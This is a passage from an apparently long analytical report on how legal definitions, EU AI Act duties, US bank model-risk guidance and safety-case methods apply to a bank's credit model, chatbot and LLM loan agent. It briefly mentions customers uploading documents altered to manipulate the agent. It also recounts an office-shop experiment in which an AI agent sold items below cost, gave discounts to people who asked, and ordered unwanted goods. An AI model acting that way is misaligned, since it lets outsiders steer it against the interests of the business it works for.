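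If a second bank used the same formula but its credit committee chose the weights in a meeting, its model would appear to fall outside the Act, because Recital 12 excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". The first bank's software learned its weights from past loans labelled "repaid" or "defaulted". That matches the Commission's description of supervised learning, which uses the example of fraud detection trained on labelled transactions. On this reading, the two models have a different legal status because of where their weights came from, even though the formula is the same and the weights perhaps are too.

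However, another part of the European Commission's guidelines excludes systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". The Commission reasons that although these models can infer, they do not go beyond "basic data processing". The wording leaves it unclear whether the exclusion covers regression itself or only software that makes regression faster. If it covers regression itself, it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own account of basic data processing, which involves no learning at any stage of a system's life, because fitting weights to past loans is learning.

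Annex III of the Act lists the assessment of people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, with a few exceptions. A court might well reject a broad exclusion, because it would exempt one of the most common credit-scoring methods from requirements that legislators wrote partly for credit scoring, while still covering more complex models that do the same job.

Two of the Commission's other criteria could cause problems. It suggests that long and established use may indicate that a system is only basic data processing. Taken seriously, this would let a technique drop out of the definition just because it has been in use for a long time. The Commission also excludes systems whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". Its examples are trivial, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. But read literally, the test would exclude a large neural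 network that forecast no better than the average, then include it once its developers improved it.

The Commission's treatment of chess programs is puzzling because it counts search as an AI technique but excludes from the definition a program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by fixed rules of thumb. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked largely this way.

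The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, so this affects fewer companies than it might seem to. The main duty for a chatbot that only answers questions about loans is to make sure customers know they are dealing with a machine. Separate rules cover the general-purpose model the chatbot runs on.

### "Quantitative estimates" in US banks

US bank supervisors started with a narrower definition of a model. In their 2011 guidance (SR 11-7 at the Federal Reserve), the Federal Reserve and OCC defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The inputs could be entirely qualitative or based on expert judgement, as long as the output was quantitative. The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017.

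This definition depends more on a system's output than on how the system works. If a bank had given an LLM an applicant's letter and obtained a default probability of 7%, the LLM would probably have counted as a model under the 2011 guidance. The same LLM would not have counted as a model when it answered the applicant's question about fees. A bank could have argued either way about an LLM that sorted complaints into "urgent" and "routine".

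On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and its partner agencies replaced that text with SR 26-2, which keeps the phrase "quantitative estimates" but narrows the definition of a model. A model now has to be "complex", and the definition excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The footnote on generative and agentic AI explicitly excludes those systems too, whatever kind of output they produce.

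The footnote makes no practical difference for the loan chatbot, because the chatbot was never a model. But an LLM that returned a default probability arguably met the 2011 definition, and it is not covered now if it counts as generative AI. The footnote does not define generative AI, and it keeps "non-generative, non-agentic AI models" in scope. A bank that retrained an LLM to return only a number could therefore argue either that the LLM is covered or that it is not.

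The loan agent may also pass an applicant's income to the bank's credit model, which is still in scope. The Federal Reserve counts interactions and dependencies among models as part of a bank's aggregate model risk. The agent is not a model under the guidance, so its link to the credit model does not clearly count. However, the quality of a model's inputs counts towards that model's own risk, so staff who validate the credit model could still discover the agent's misreadings by checking where the income figure came from.

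For the excluded systems, banks still rely on their general risk management, though the agencies' planned request for information may lead to more specific guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, said the request would come "in the near future" and would cover model risk management generally as well as AI. A request for information only invites comments, so any new guidance would come later. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), a law firm's briefing from May, and the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from July, both described the request as still to come.

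Some of the pressure for new guidance came from inside the Federal Reserve. Goodwin reported that Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, called for an assessment of whether existing AI guidance is "fit for the future".

Supervisors acted without waiting for the consultation. *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks about AI governance, vendor risk and kill switches in routine examinations. Then, on 4 November, the OCC issued its framework for examiners. According to Morrison Foerster, the framework treats certain principles of model risk management as potentially instructive for generative and agentic systems, and suggests adapting them to systems whose answers vary or that an outside supplier keeps updating.

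Less than seven months after the agencies excluded these systems from the guidance, one of them suggested that its examiners could borrow from the same principles. This is fairly good evidence that the duties still suited these systems after the definition stopped fitting them. The 2011 definition needs amending to cover chatbots and agents, but so far the agencies have narrowed it instead. They may have had good reasons, such as not wanting to apply validation guidance to systems they did not yet know how to validate.

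### Human judgement in Canada and synthetic content in China

Some older texts covered generative systems without being revised. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019, defines an automated decision system as technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". It lists techniques as examples, from rule-based systems to neural networks, but does not limit the definition to them. The directive applies when a federal department uses such a system for an administrative decision about a client, meaning one that affects the client's legal rights, privileges or interests.

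The directive covers a system that "assists" an official's judgement, whether it produces a number or a paragraph. It therefore applies when a department uses an LLM to summarise benefit claims for the official who decides them. A definition limited to systems that replace an official would have excluded this use, even though a summary that leaves out a claimant's disability can determine the outcome of the claim.

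The same definition does not cover a generative system that informs people without helping anyone make a decision. If a department's website chatbot gives a claimant the wrong deadline, she may lose a benefit even though no official relied on the chatbot. Companies can already be held liable for such errors under general law. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares.

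China took a different approach in its rules on algorithmic recommendation for internet services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other bodies issued on 31 December 2021. Article 2 covers services that provide information to users with algorithms for generation and synthesis, personalised feeds, ranking, search filtering, or scheduling and decision-making. The drafters probably had deepfakes and fabricated news in mind more than chatbots, since the rules require labels on synthetic information and prohibit fake news. But a chatbot generates text and provides it to users, so the rules applied to chatbots from 1 March 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out.

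The Chinese list covers a public chatbot more directly than the Canadian definition does, even though the list names specific techniques and the definition, apart from its examples, is technology-neutral. Through luck as well as foresight, the list included the technique that such chatbots use.

The definition in China's 2021 rules covered generative systems, but the rules did not include everything regulators wanted to require of those systems. Regulators therefore issued rules on "deep synthesis" in November 2022 and interim measures on generative AI services in July 2023. The 2023 measures still require providers whose services could influence public opinion to register their algorithms under the 2021 rules.

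### Three systems against eight definitions

The table below applies each definition to the bank's three systems. It treats the Canadian directive as if it bound banks and, for the Chinese rules, assumes that the bank operates in China. The answers are judgements based on the wording, and the last column gives the words or facts that decided them.

| Definition | Scoring model | Chatbot | Agent | What decides it |
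|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Yes | Probably | Yes | An answer has to pass as a "prediction"; filing a form is a decision |
| AI Act proposal, 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Annex I includes both statistics and deep learning |
| OECD, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Content", and an open list of outputs |
| AI Act, 2024 | Disputed if it uses logistic regression | Yes | Yes, on the Commission's preliminary view | The meaning of "infers" |
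| US model guidance, 2011 | Yes | No | No | "Quantitative estimates" |
| US model guidance, 2026 | Yes | No | No | The same phrase, and the footnote |
| Canada, 2019 | Yes | Not for general answers | Only if a loan officer relies on its work | "Assists or replaces" human judgement |
| China, 2021 | Probably not | Yes | In part | Generation, and providing information to users |

The agent fits the OECD's 2019 definition better than the chatbot does, because the agent acts and the OECD had always included decisions that influence virtual environments. The Chinese rules fit the chatbot better, because they cover what the agent tells the customer but are a poor fit when the agent sends a form to someone else.

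A bank with customers in both the United States and the EU could find that its two oldest systems fall under different definitions. US model guidance covers its logistic-regression credit score but not its chatbot, while the AI Act covers the chatbot but may not cover the credit score. A single inventory for both purposes would have to list systems that only one of the definitions covers and record which rules apply to each.

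## Requirements that assume a known purpose

A definition determines whether the EU AI Act covers a system, but most of the Act's duties depend on what the system is for. A stand-alone system is high-risk only if its intended purpose includes one of the uses listed in Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness. Under Article 3(12), the intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts its own name on it.

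According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's purpose matters both for classifying it and for assessing whether it meets the requirements. A bank can decide how accurate a credit score needs to be because it knows what the score is for and how much an error would cost. But nobody can set a single accuracy requirement that suits every use of a large language model.

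Two sets are enough to express the rule. Let *U* be the uses that the provider specifies and *H* the high-risk uses in Annex III. Leaving exceptions aside, the high-risk duties apply when the sets overlap:

$$U \cap H \neq \varnothing$$

For the bank's scoring model, *U* contains only credit scoring, which is also in *H*. The provider of an LLM can change which duties apply to the same model by specifying different uses. If it specifies only "drafting and summarising text", *U* and *H* don't overlap and the duties don't apply, although a customer can still paste in a loan application and ask whether to approve it. If it specifies "any task", *U* contains all of *H*, and the provider would have to meet the requirements for marking exams, examining asylum claims and dispatching ambulances before it could sell a writing assistant.

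### How general-purpose models got their own chapter

The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) recounts that the Commission's 2021 proposal distinguished unacceptable, high and limited risk, and that the Council and Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose AI models. In between, the Council tried two approaches, neither satisfactory. Under a compromise text from November 2021, placing a general-purpose system on the market would not by itself have brought it under the regulation. The Council's position of December 2022 extended adapted high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk uses, but exempted providers that explicitly excluded all such uses in their instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, but a provider could still have avoided the requirements by adding a few lines to a manual.

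The final Act applies a different test to models. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. As a rough indicator, the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives training compute of more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as a multiplication, for a model that can generate language, or images or video from text.

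None of the duties on providers of these models requires them to know how customers will use the models. Article 53 requires providers to document how they trained, tested and evaluated the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

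Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning risks that arise from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the EU's economy or society. Their providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission says the threshold is meant to capture models that match or exceed the most advanced so far, and estimates that training one costs tens of millions of euros.

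A common estimate of training compute, *C*, multiplies the number of parameters *N* (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of training tokens *D*, and then by six, for the calculations that each parameter needs per token:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text takes about 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the systemic-risk threshold. Training a model with one billion parameters on the same text takes about 10^23 FLOP, near the indicator for a general-purpose model.

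A developer can calculate a model's training compute before the model has any users, which is a major advantage over classifying it by purpose. But compute doesn't directly measure capability, so a developer with more efficient methods could build an equally capable model below the threshold. The Act partly accounts for this by also letting the Commission designate a model by decision and amend the threshold.

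Compute also determines when a company that adapts somebody else's model becomes a model provider itself. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's briefing, explains that the Act didn't specify when this happens and that the Commission's guidelines for model providers set the threshold at one third of the original training compute. Suppose the bank trained the 100-billion-parameter model further on 50 million tokens of its own loan correspondence. That would take about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly 1/100,000 of the threshold. Even a company that exceeded the threshold would have duties only for its own modification, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*.

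The 2021 proposal is best described as missing a requirement. Its purpose-based duties still worked for systems with a purpose, but it had no duties for a model that its provider supplied without a purpose.

### When a disclaimer is not enough

The new chapter covers models, but a general-purpose assistant is an AI system built on a model. The question of a system's purpose therefore came up again for assistants, and the European Commission addressed it in its draft guidelines of 19 May 2026.

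Paragraph 12 of the draft treats a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit the system's use or exclude high-risk uses. The system then counts as high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The European Commission looks at the contract, usage policy and advertising as well as the instructions. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service won't help if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them. Limits on use should be "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials".

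For example, a provider's terms might forbid credit decisions while its website shows a loan officer using the assistant to approve applications. Under the draft, the website would probably outweigh the terms. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) interprets paragraph 12 as effectively presuming that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. The law firm adds that many providers advertise uses in recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, all of which touch on Annex III.

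This closes the easiest loophole, but it strains the Act's wording somewhat. Article 3(12) concerns the use that a provider intends, and the Commission distinguishes this from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which by definition lies outside the intended purpose. Paragraph 12 nevertheless uses foreseeability to help establish what a provider intended. A provider that had said nothing about credit scoring could argue that the Commission was treating silence as intention. The Commission could reply that "suitable for every task" is a statement about use that includes credit scoring. The Commission's argument seems stronger where the advertising really is that broad, and weaker where a provider merely forgot to mention credit. The guidelines are not binding, so only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the point.

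A provider that accepts the high-risk label for its general assistant still has to show that the assistant is accurate and robust enough for each high-risk purpose, and there is no obvious limit to how many purposes that covers. The draft allows providers to exclude those uses properly, in every document, and most would presumably rather do that.

The consultation closed on 23 July 2026. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, so the wording of paragraph 12 may still change.

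### Three companies behind one agent

Suppose one company develops an LLM, another builds the loan agent on it, and the bank offers the agent to customers. Nannini and colleagues distinguish the model's provider from the provider of the system built on it, and say that the deployer, which uses the system, has duties too. The table shows the main duties under the AI Act for two versions of the agent.

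| Company | If the agent only helps people apply | If the agent helps assess creditworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Article 53 duties, and Article 55 duties if the model has systemic risk | The same, plus a written agreement with the agent builder on information, technical access and assistance |
| Agent builder | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | The full high-risk requirements, including risk management, testing and an assessment of conformity before sale |
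| Bank | Few specific duties, though data protection and consumer law apply | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, keep its logs and assess its effect on fundamental rights |

The bank can become the provider of a high-risk system without writing any software. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the official text as amended to July 2026, this happens if a company puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently. Banks usually want their own name on the app. A company also becomes the provider if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. This could happen if the bank bought an agent for filling in forms and its loan officers then started asking the agent which applicants looked reliable.

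When either happens, the original provider stops being the provider of that system but has to help the new provider. Since the 2026 amendments, this help explicitly includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider doesn't have to give any of this help if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A disclaimer can therefore still protect a supplier from this duty, and a bank that ignored it would have to document a high-risk system without any right under Article 25 to the supplier's help.

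Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines would change this allocation. The rule on changed purposes applies only to systems that were not already high-risk. If the supplier had advertised its agent for every banking task, the agent would count as high-risk from the start, and the supplier could not pass the duties to the bank by pointing out that the bank chose to use it for credit.

Model developers have had duties since August 2025, but the requirements for high-risk systems under Annex III apply only from 2 December 2027, which leaves a gap in obligations along the supply chain until then. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026), a report from the Brussels research centre CERRE, described the Commission's guidelines on responsibilities along the chain as still in development.

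Dividing the duties also assumes that each company knows enough to carry out its share. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that agents widen existing information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers. In their view, the Act tacitly assumes systems with clear boundaries, fairly stable risks and well-defined human roles. If the bank's agent files an application with the wrong income, the model may have misread the payslip, the builder's software may have passed on the wrong page, or the bank may have supplied an outdated form, and each company can see only part of what happened.

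### A safety case for a component with one job

Safety engineers also depend on a known purpose, because they write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. In 2021, Richard Hawkins, Colin Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published a method for writing safety cases for machine learning, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (AMLAS).

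AMLAS begins after engineers have analysed the hazards of the whole system and decided which safety requirements belong to the machine-learning component. York's main example is a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The car must not hit anyone, so the object-detection component must locate people on or near the crossing while the car still has room to stop. Engineers turn this into targets for the model, such as how precisely it must locate a person in each camera image and in what lighting it must be able to do so.

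The table below applies the six stages to the loan agent. The verdicts are judgements, with reasons beside them.

| AMLAS stage | What engineers do | With the loan agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Allocate safety requirements to the component for a described environment | They can require it to copy the income correctly, but it can also do harm in ways unrelated to any task they gave it | Amended: limits on actions as well as requirements for tasks |
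| Safety requirements | Set measurable targets for performance and robustness | Easy for figures on a form; "does not mislead the applicant" needs a marking scheme | Kept with a new method |
| Data management | Derive data requirements from the targets, then collect data | The builder can collect test cases, but the model developer chose the training data without knowing about loans | Amended: applies to data the builder controls |
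| Model learning | Train a model to meet the targets and record the choices | The model existed before the targets did | Failed: the company that trained it had no targets, and the company with targets did not train it |
| Verification | Test the model on data kept apart from development | The builder can run complete applications with known answers | Kept with a new method |
| Deployment | Integrate the component and watch for breaches of the assumptions | The builder can monitor actions as well as outputs | Kept with a new method |

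The stages depend on each other, so the failure at the fourth is more serious than its single row suggests. In AMLAS, an engineer should be able to trace each hazard to a target, and each target to the data and design choices that met it. With an LLM, a link in the middle is missing, so the safety argument has to rest mostly on tests.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also published its first usable guidance on machine learning in 2021, for Level 1 applications, which assist a human. An applicant describes the users, their tasks and how the system will operate, then defines the operational design domain, the conditions in which the machine-learning part is meant to work. The domain determines what data the applicant needs. After training, the applicant verifies the model, builds it into the aircraft's software and hardware, and verifies it again there. EASA adds objectives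 for explaining outputs to users and reducing any remaining risk.

For a camera system that finds the runway, the domain might consist of altitude, angle of approach, visibility, time of day and type of runway. If engineers divide each of these five into four ranges, they get 4^5, or 1,024, combinations. They can check that the data contain enough images of each combination, and they can have the system warn the pilot when the aircraft leaves the domain.

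This process already fails for an LLM when engineers try to define the domain. They can describe the camera images that matter with a few physical quantities, but they have no equally good list for what a loan applicant might write. They could start with language, length and topic, but none of these separates a harmless question about early repayment from one that leads the chatbot to invent a fee. The number of possible messages is not really the difficulty. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 messages of 20 tokens, but camera images have even more possible combinations of pixels.

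EASA's second issue, in March 2024, kept the operational design domain, extended the guidance to Level 2, in which people and AI systems work as a team, and added objectives for systems that communicate in spoken language. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Ibrahim Habli, Hawkins and colleagues at York argue that a safety case should cover the whole system, whether the AI inside it is narrow or general-purpose. They keep the older principles of attention to context, traceability and effort in proportion to risk, and give particular attention to hazardous behaviour that emerges from advanced models' capabilities and to the open settings in which companies deploy them. Their approach retains the safety case but drops the assumption that a component's allocated job is a good guide to everything it might do.

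### Whether a narrow deployment restores the old method

One could reasonably reply that a bank wouldn't deploy an LLM "for everything." If it restricts its agent to collecting documents and filing loan applications, the agent has a known purpose again, and lawyers and engineers can go back to their usual methods.

Much of this is right. With a narrow task, the agent builder can set a target, such as entering the wrong income in fewer than one application in a thousand, and test it. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5% gives a useful rule for small error rates:

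$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So 3,000 test applications without an error would support the claim at the usual 95% confidence level. A general assistant could not pass an equivalent test for "any task", because there would be no agreed set of tasks to sample from.

The calculation holds only if the test applications resemble the real ones. Restricting the agent's purpose does little to restrict what it reads. Customers will upload blurred photographs, payslips in other languages and, occasionally, documents that someone has altered to manipulate the agent. The builder can refuse some of these, for instance by accepting only payslips in a known format. This would restore something like an operational design domain, but it would also turn some customers away.

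How the bank enforces the restriction also matters. An instruction such as "only help with loan applications" leaves the model able to do other things, whereas software that gives the agent no way to send email prevents it from emailing documents to a stranger, whatever the model produces. Nannini and colleagues therefore want providers to start with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. For the loan agent, that inventory would be a better basis for scoping than a description of its purpose.

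An experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues recount offers some evidence that a narrow purpose is not enough. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop and told it to stock popular items, set prices and make a profit. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. It also offered to deliver products in person, and contacted the company's security team when told that it was a computer program. A later version, with better models and a second agent as its "CEO", did much better at Anthropic's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. These were informal trials of models that are now old, and they do not establish a failure rate for a loan agent. But the purpose was equally narrow in both offices, and the agent's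 performance depended heavily on the people it dealt with.

The agent's legal position is also unclear, even though its purpose is narrow. In its draft, the European Commission places systems that help applicants understand or complete a credit application outside the high-risk category, as long as they take no part in the credit assessment. The bank's agent fits that description fairly well. But the Commission also treats several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, explicitly including agentic systems that coordinate through linked actions. This may apply to the bank's agent, because the scoring model uses the income figure that the agent copies from a payslip, and an error could turn an approval into a refusal.

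The bank could answer that the agent only does what applicants do for themselves, and that nobody treats a mistyped form as part of the bank's credit assessment. This is probably the better reading if the agent works for the applicant, who sees the form before it is submitted. It is harder to defend if the agent sends its figures straight to the scoring model, or leaves out documents it classifies as unimportant. The Commission does not let a provider avoid the high-risk category just by adding human involvement, such as a loan officer who approves the result.

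Narrowing the use of the bank's agent therefore restores the parts of the old method that depend on knowing the task, including measurable targets and tests with known answers. The bank still needs technical limits on the agent's actions, and it has to check the purpose again whenever it connects the agent to another system.

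## Requirements on data, accuracy and bias testing

Once a provider has defined a system's purpose, it can decide what data the system needs and how well it must perform. Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets the data requirements for high-risk systems. It covers training data, which developers use to fit a model; validation data, which they use to tune it; and testing data, which they use to measure how well it performs.

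### "Free of errors and complete"

The European Commission's 2021 proposal required all three kinds of data set to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". The adopted wording is less strict. The European Commission's *Article 10* (official text as amended to July 2026) requires data sets to be "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose, and as complete and free of errors as possible.

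Nobody could have met the original wording, even for credit scoring. Suppose a bank trains its scoring model on 100,000 past loans, with twenty facts about each. If clerks got one entry in a thousand wrong, the data contain 2,000 errors. The bank could correct many of them, but it could never make the data complete, because it doesn't know whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. The clause therefore fails the feasibility test for the older predictive models, so its softening isn't evidence that LLMs made it impossible to meet.

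The European Commission's summary above the article, which is marked as not legally binding, still uses the old wording and calls for data sets that are "relevant, representative, and free of errors".

In other respects the adopted text is stricter. The proposal required providers to examine their data for possible biases, and Article 10 also requires appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. It emphasizes cases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs. For example, if the bank refuses most applicants from one district, its next training set will contain few repaid loans from there. Providers must also consider where their data came from and, for personal data, why it was first collected.

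### Data that somebody else chose

If the bank's agent helps to assess creditworthiness, it is a high-risk system and Article 10 applies to it. But the company that built the agent did not train the LLM inside it, and it is unclear how much of Article 10 the company has to satisfy.

Paragraph 1 applies the quality criteria to systems that "make use of techniques involving the training of AI models". For systems developed without such techniques, paragraph 6 applies the criteria only to testing data. A builder could argue that its own development involved no training, so the criteria cover only its test data. The phrase "whenever such data sets are used" in paragraph 1 gives this argument some support. The opposing argument is that the agent contains a trained model, and that paragraph 6 is for software that nobody trained, such as a set of hand-written rules. This reading seems closer to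 the wording, and it stops companies from avoiding the duty by buying a model. But it would also make the builder responsible for a huge collection of text that it has never seen.

The table shows what each company could realistically check. The entries are judgements based on who holds the data.

| Subject of the duty | Bank with its own scoring model | Builder of an agent on a bought LLM |
|---|---|---|
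| Origin of the data | Look in the loan files | Ask the model developer, or read its public summary of the training content |
| Representativeness | Compare past borrowers with current applicants | Draw test cases from the bank's customers |
| Errors | Compare entries with the original documents | Correct the test cases and the documents the agent consults |
| Bias | Compare scores between groups | Compare results between groups, or change only the name on an application and run it again |

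Recital 67 of the Act lets companies meet the data requirements through certified outside services that verify data governance, the integrity of data sets and training practices. The builder would still depend on the model developer to give such a service access.

Comparing groups can require data on ethnicity or health, to which EU law gives special protection. The original Act gave providers of high-risk systems a limited legal basis for using such data to find and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, extended that basis to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other systems and models, though only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. One reason for the change was that deployers' own actions can cause bias. The bank can now check the agent's results for bias itself, which is useful when it cannot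 check the training data.

The duty to control training data is best described as "amended". It still makes sense for whoever holds the data, but a company further down the supply chain needs a duty to test instead. Article 10 doesn't apply yet, so there is no enforcement record to check this against.

### Validating the bank's three systems

US bank supervisors have expected banks to test models they did not build since at least 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the letter known as SR 11-7 that introduced that year's guidance, applies validation equally to a bank's own models and to those it buys. "Validation" here means checking the whole model, and it has three core elements:

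- Evaluation of conceptual soundness examines the design of the model and the evidence for its methods and variables.
- Ongoing monitoring checks that the model still performs as intended when products, customers or markets change.
- Outcomes analysis compares the model's outputs with what actually happened.

Someone assessing the conceptual soundness of the scoring model can ask why it uses years in the current job and whether published research supports that choice. They can also inspect the weights. If each missed payment improved an applicant's score, they would know something was wrong before any borrower defaulted.

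They can't inspect the LLM behind the chatbot in this way. Its developers did not pick twenty variables, and the bank probably has no access to its parameters. The bank can assess the parts it designed, such as which product documents the chatbot consults and what it does when they contain no answer. It can also ask whether the agent needs permission to submit a form before the customer has seen it. But the bank's main reason for trusting the LLM itself will be its good test results, so outcomes analysis provides much of the assurance that a review of conceptual soundness would otherwise give.

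In their 2026 revision, the Federal Reserve and OCC accept that for some models, benchmarking against other models or measures of interpretability may be more practical than evaluating theoretical construction. They acknowledge that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methodology. Both passages would fit LLMs well, but the revision excludes generative AI.

Back-testing, a form of outcomes analysis, compares forecasts with actual outcomes from a period the developers did not use to build the model. If the scoring model predicts default within twelve months, the bank has to wait twelve months to compare its forecasts with outcomes. The bank can check the agent's forms against payslips the same day, while testing the chatbot still requires a sample of marked answers.

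| Element | Scoring model | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Kept: examine variables and weights | Amended: examine the bank's own design and rely on tests for the LLM | Amended: the same, plus the agent's permissions |
| Outcomes analysis | Kept: compare forecasts with defaults | Amended: needs a rule for who marks the answers and how many | Kept with a new method: compare forms with documents |

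These verdicts do not take into account the definition of a model, which excludes the chatbot and the agent. A footnote in the 2011 letter said that qualitative approaches outside the definition "should also be subject to a rigorous control process". The Federal Reserve also advised banks that could not use the normal validation tools to pay more attention to the model's limitations, inform senior management of them and consider restricting the model's use. A bank that can't validate its chatbot's explanations of fees could follow that advice today by making the chatbot quote the fee table.

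### How much a test result proves

Suppose staff mark 1,000 of the chatbot's answers and find 950 correct. At the usual 95% confidence level, the margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.95\times 0.05}{1000}}\approx 0.0135$$

or 1.35 percentage points. The chatbot's true accuracy on questions of this kind is probably between 93.65% and 96.35%. With 100 answers the margin would be 4.3 points. The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If staff wrote 100 questions and reworded each of them ten times, the chatbot would tend to get all ten versions right or all ten wrong, and the real margin could be nearly as wide as for 100 answers.

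An agent needs another calculation, because one application involves many steps. If the loan agent is right 99% of the time at each step, and errors at different steps are independent, its chance of completing 50 steps without an error is

$$0.99^{50}\approx 0.605$$

The system makes at least one mistake in about 40% of applications. To complete 95% of them without error, it would have to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

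Testing individual steps also gives a false sense of precision, so it is much better to test complete applications. If the figure of 99% came from 1,000 test steps, the true figure could be anywhere from about 98.4% to 99.6%. Over 50 steps, that range widens to between 45% and 82%.

Errors are rarely independent in practice. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes for four customers in five, but is right only 95% of the time per step for the fifth, whose payslip is in another language. Its average per step is still 99%, and it now completes about 82% of all applications without error, but only about 8% of those from customers with foreign-language payslips. The 2021 proposal could have exposed this serious problem, which the average hides, because it required providers' instructions to specify performance for the people or groups the system was intended to be used on.

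The calculation also leaves out error correction. If a second check fixed nine in ten errors, the agent would complete about 95% of applications correctly instead of 60%.

The older testing duties remain relevant. The 2021 proposal required providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance to suit the intended purpose, and to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions. The builder can do both for an agent by counting completed applications, so the verdict is "kept with a new method". But the proposal let providers choose the metric, so a builder could accurately declare 99% for an agent by counting steps, or 60% for the same agent by counting applications.

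### Marking answers without an answer key

The chatbot's 95% accuracy depends on what staff accept as a correct answer. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 answers state the right repayment fee, but only 880 also mention that the fee is higher in the first year. Accuracy is then 95% or 88%, depending on the marking scheme. This seven-point difference is about five times the margin of error, so the bank would gain more from improving the scheme than from marking another thousand answers.

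An LLM can also give different answers when customers ask the same question. One chatbot might answer the same 95% of questions correctly every time and always get the rest wrong. Another might have a 95% chance of answering any question correctly. Both would score about 95% on a test that asked each question once. If staff asked each question five times, they could tell the chatbots apart, because the second would get about 23% of the questions wrong at least once. The bank could fix the first chatbot by finding the topics it gets wrong and adding better documents, but the second chatbot's errors aren't tied to particular topics.

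Published tests can also overstate a model's accuracy, because the model may have seen the questions during training. Suppose 30% of a test's questions were in the training text, and the model answers all of those correctly but only 80% of the others. It will score 86% on the test but answer only 80% of customers' new questions correctly. The bank can't search the training data for test questions as the model's developer can, so it should write questions from its own unpublished documents and keep them private.

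Marking thousands of answers takes time, and a bank may be tempted to have another LLM do it. Let *e* be the chatbot's true error rate, *s* the share of wrong answers that the grading model catches, and *f* the share of correct answers that it wrongly marks as errors. The error rate that the bank sees is

$$r = es + (1-e)f$$

If the grader catches 80% of the wrong answers and wrongly rejects 2% of the correct ones, a true error rate of 5% appears as 5.9%. That looks close enough. But if the bank then improves the chatbot until only 1% of its answers are wrong, the reported rate is still 2.8%, and most of the answers that the grader rejects are in fact correct. The better the chatbot gets, the more the grader's own mistakes dominate the result. People can mark a sample to measure *s* and *f*, and the bank can then recover the true rate:

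$$e = \frac{r-f}{s-f}$$

It has to repeat this whenever it changes the chatbot or the grading model, because either change can alter both rates. The sample also has to come from people who know the products, because if the chatbot and the grading model both learned the same false rule about repayment fees, the grading model will mark the error as correct.

### Ten principles for medical devices

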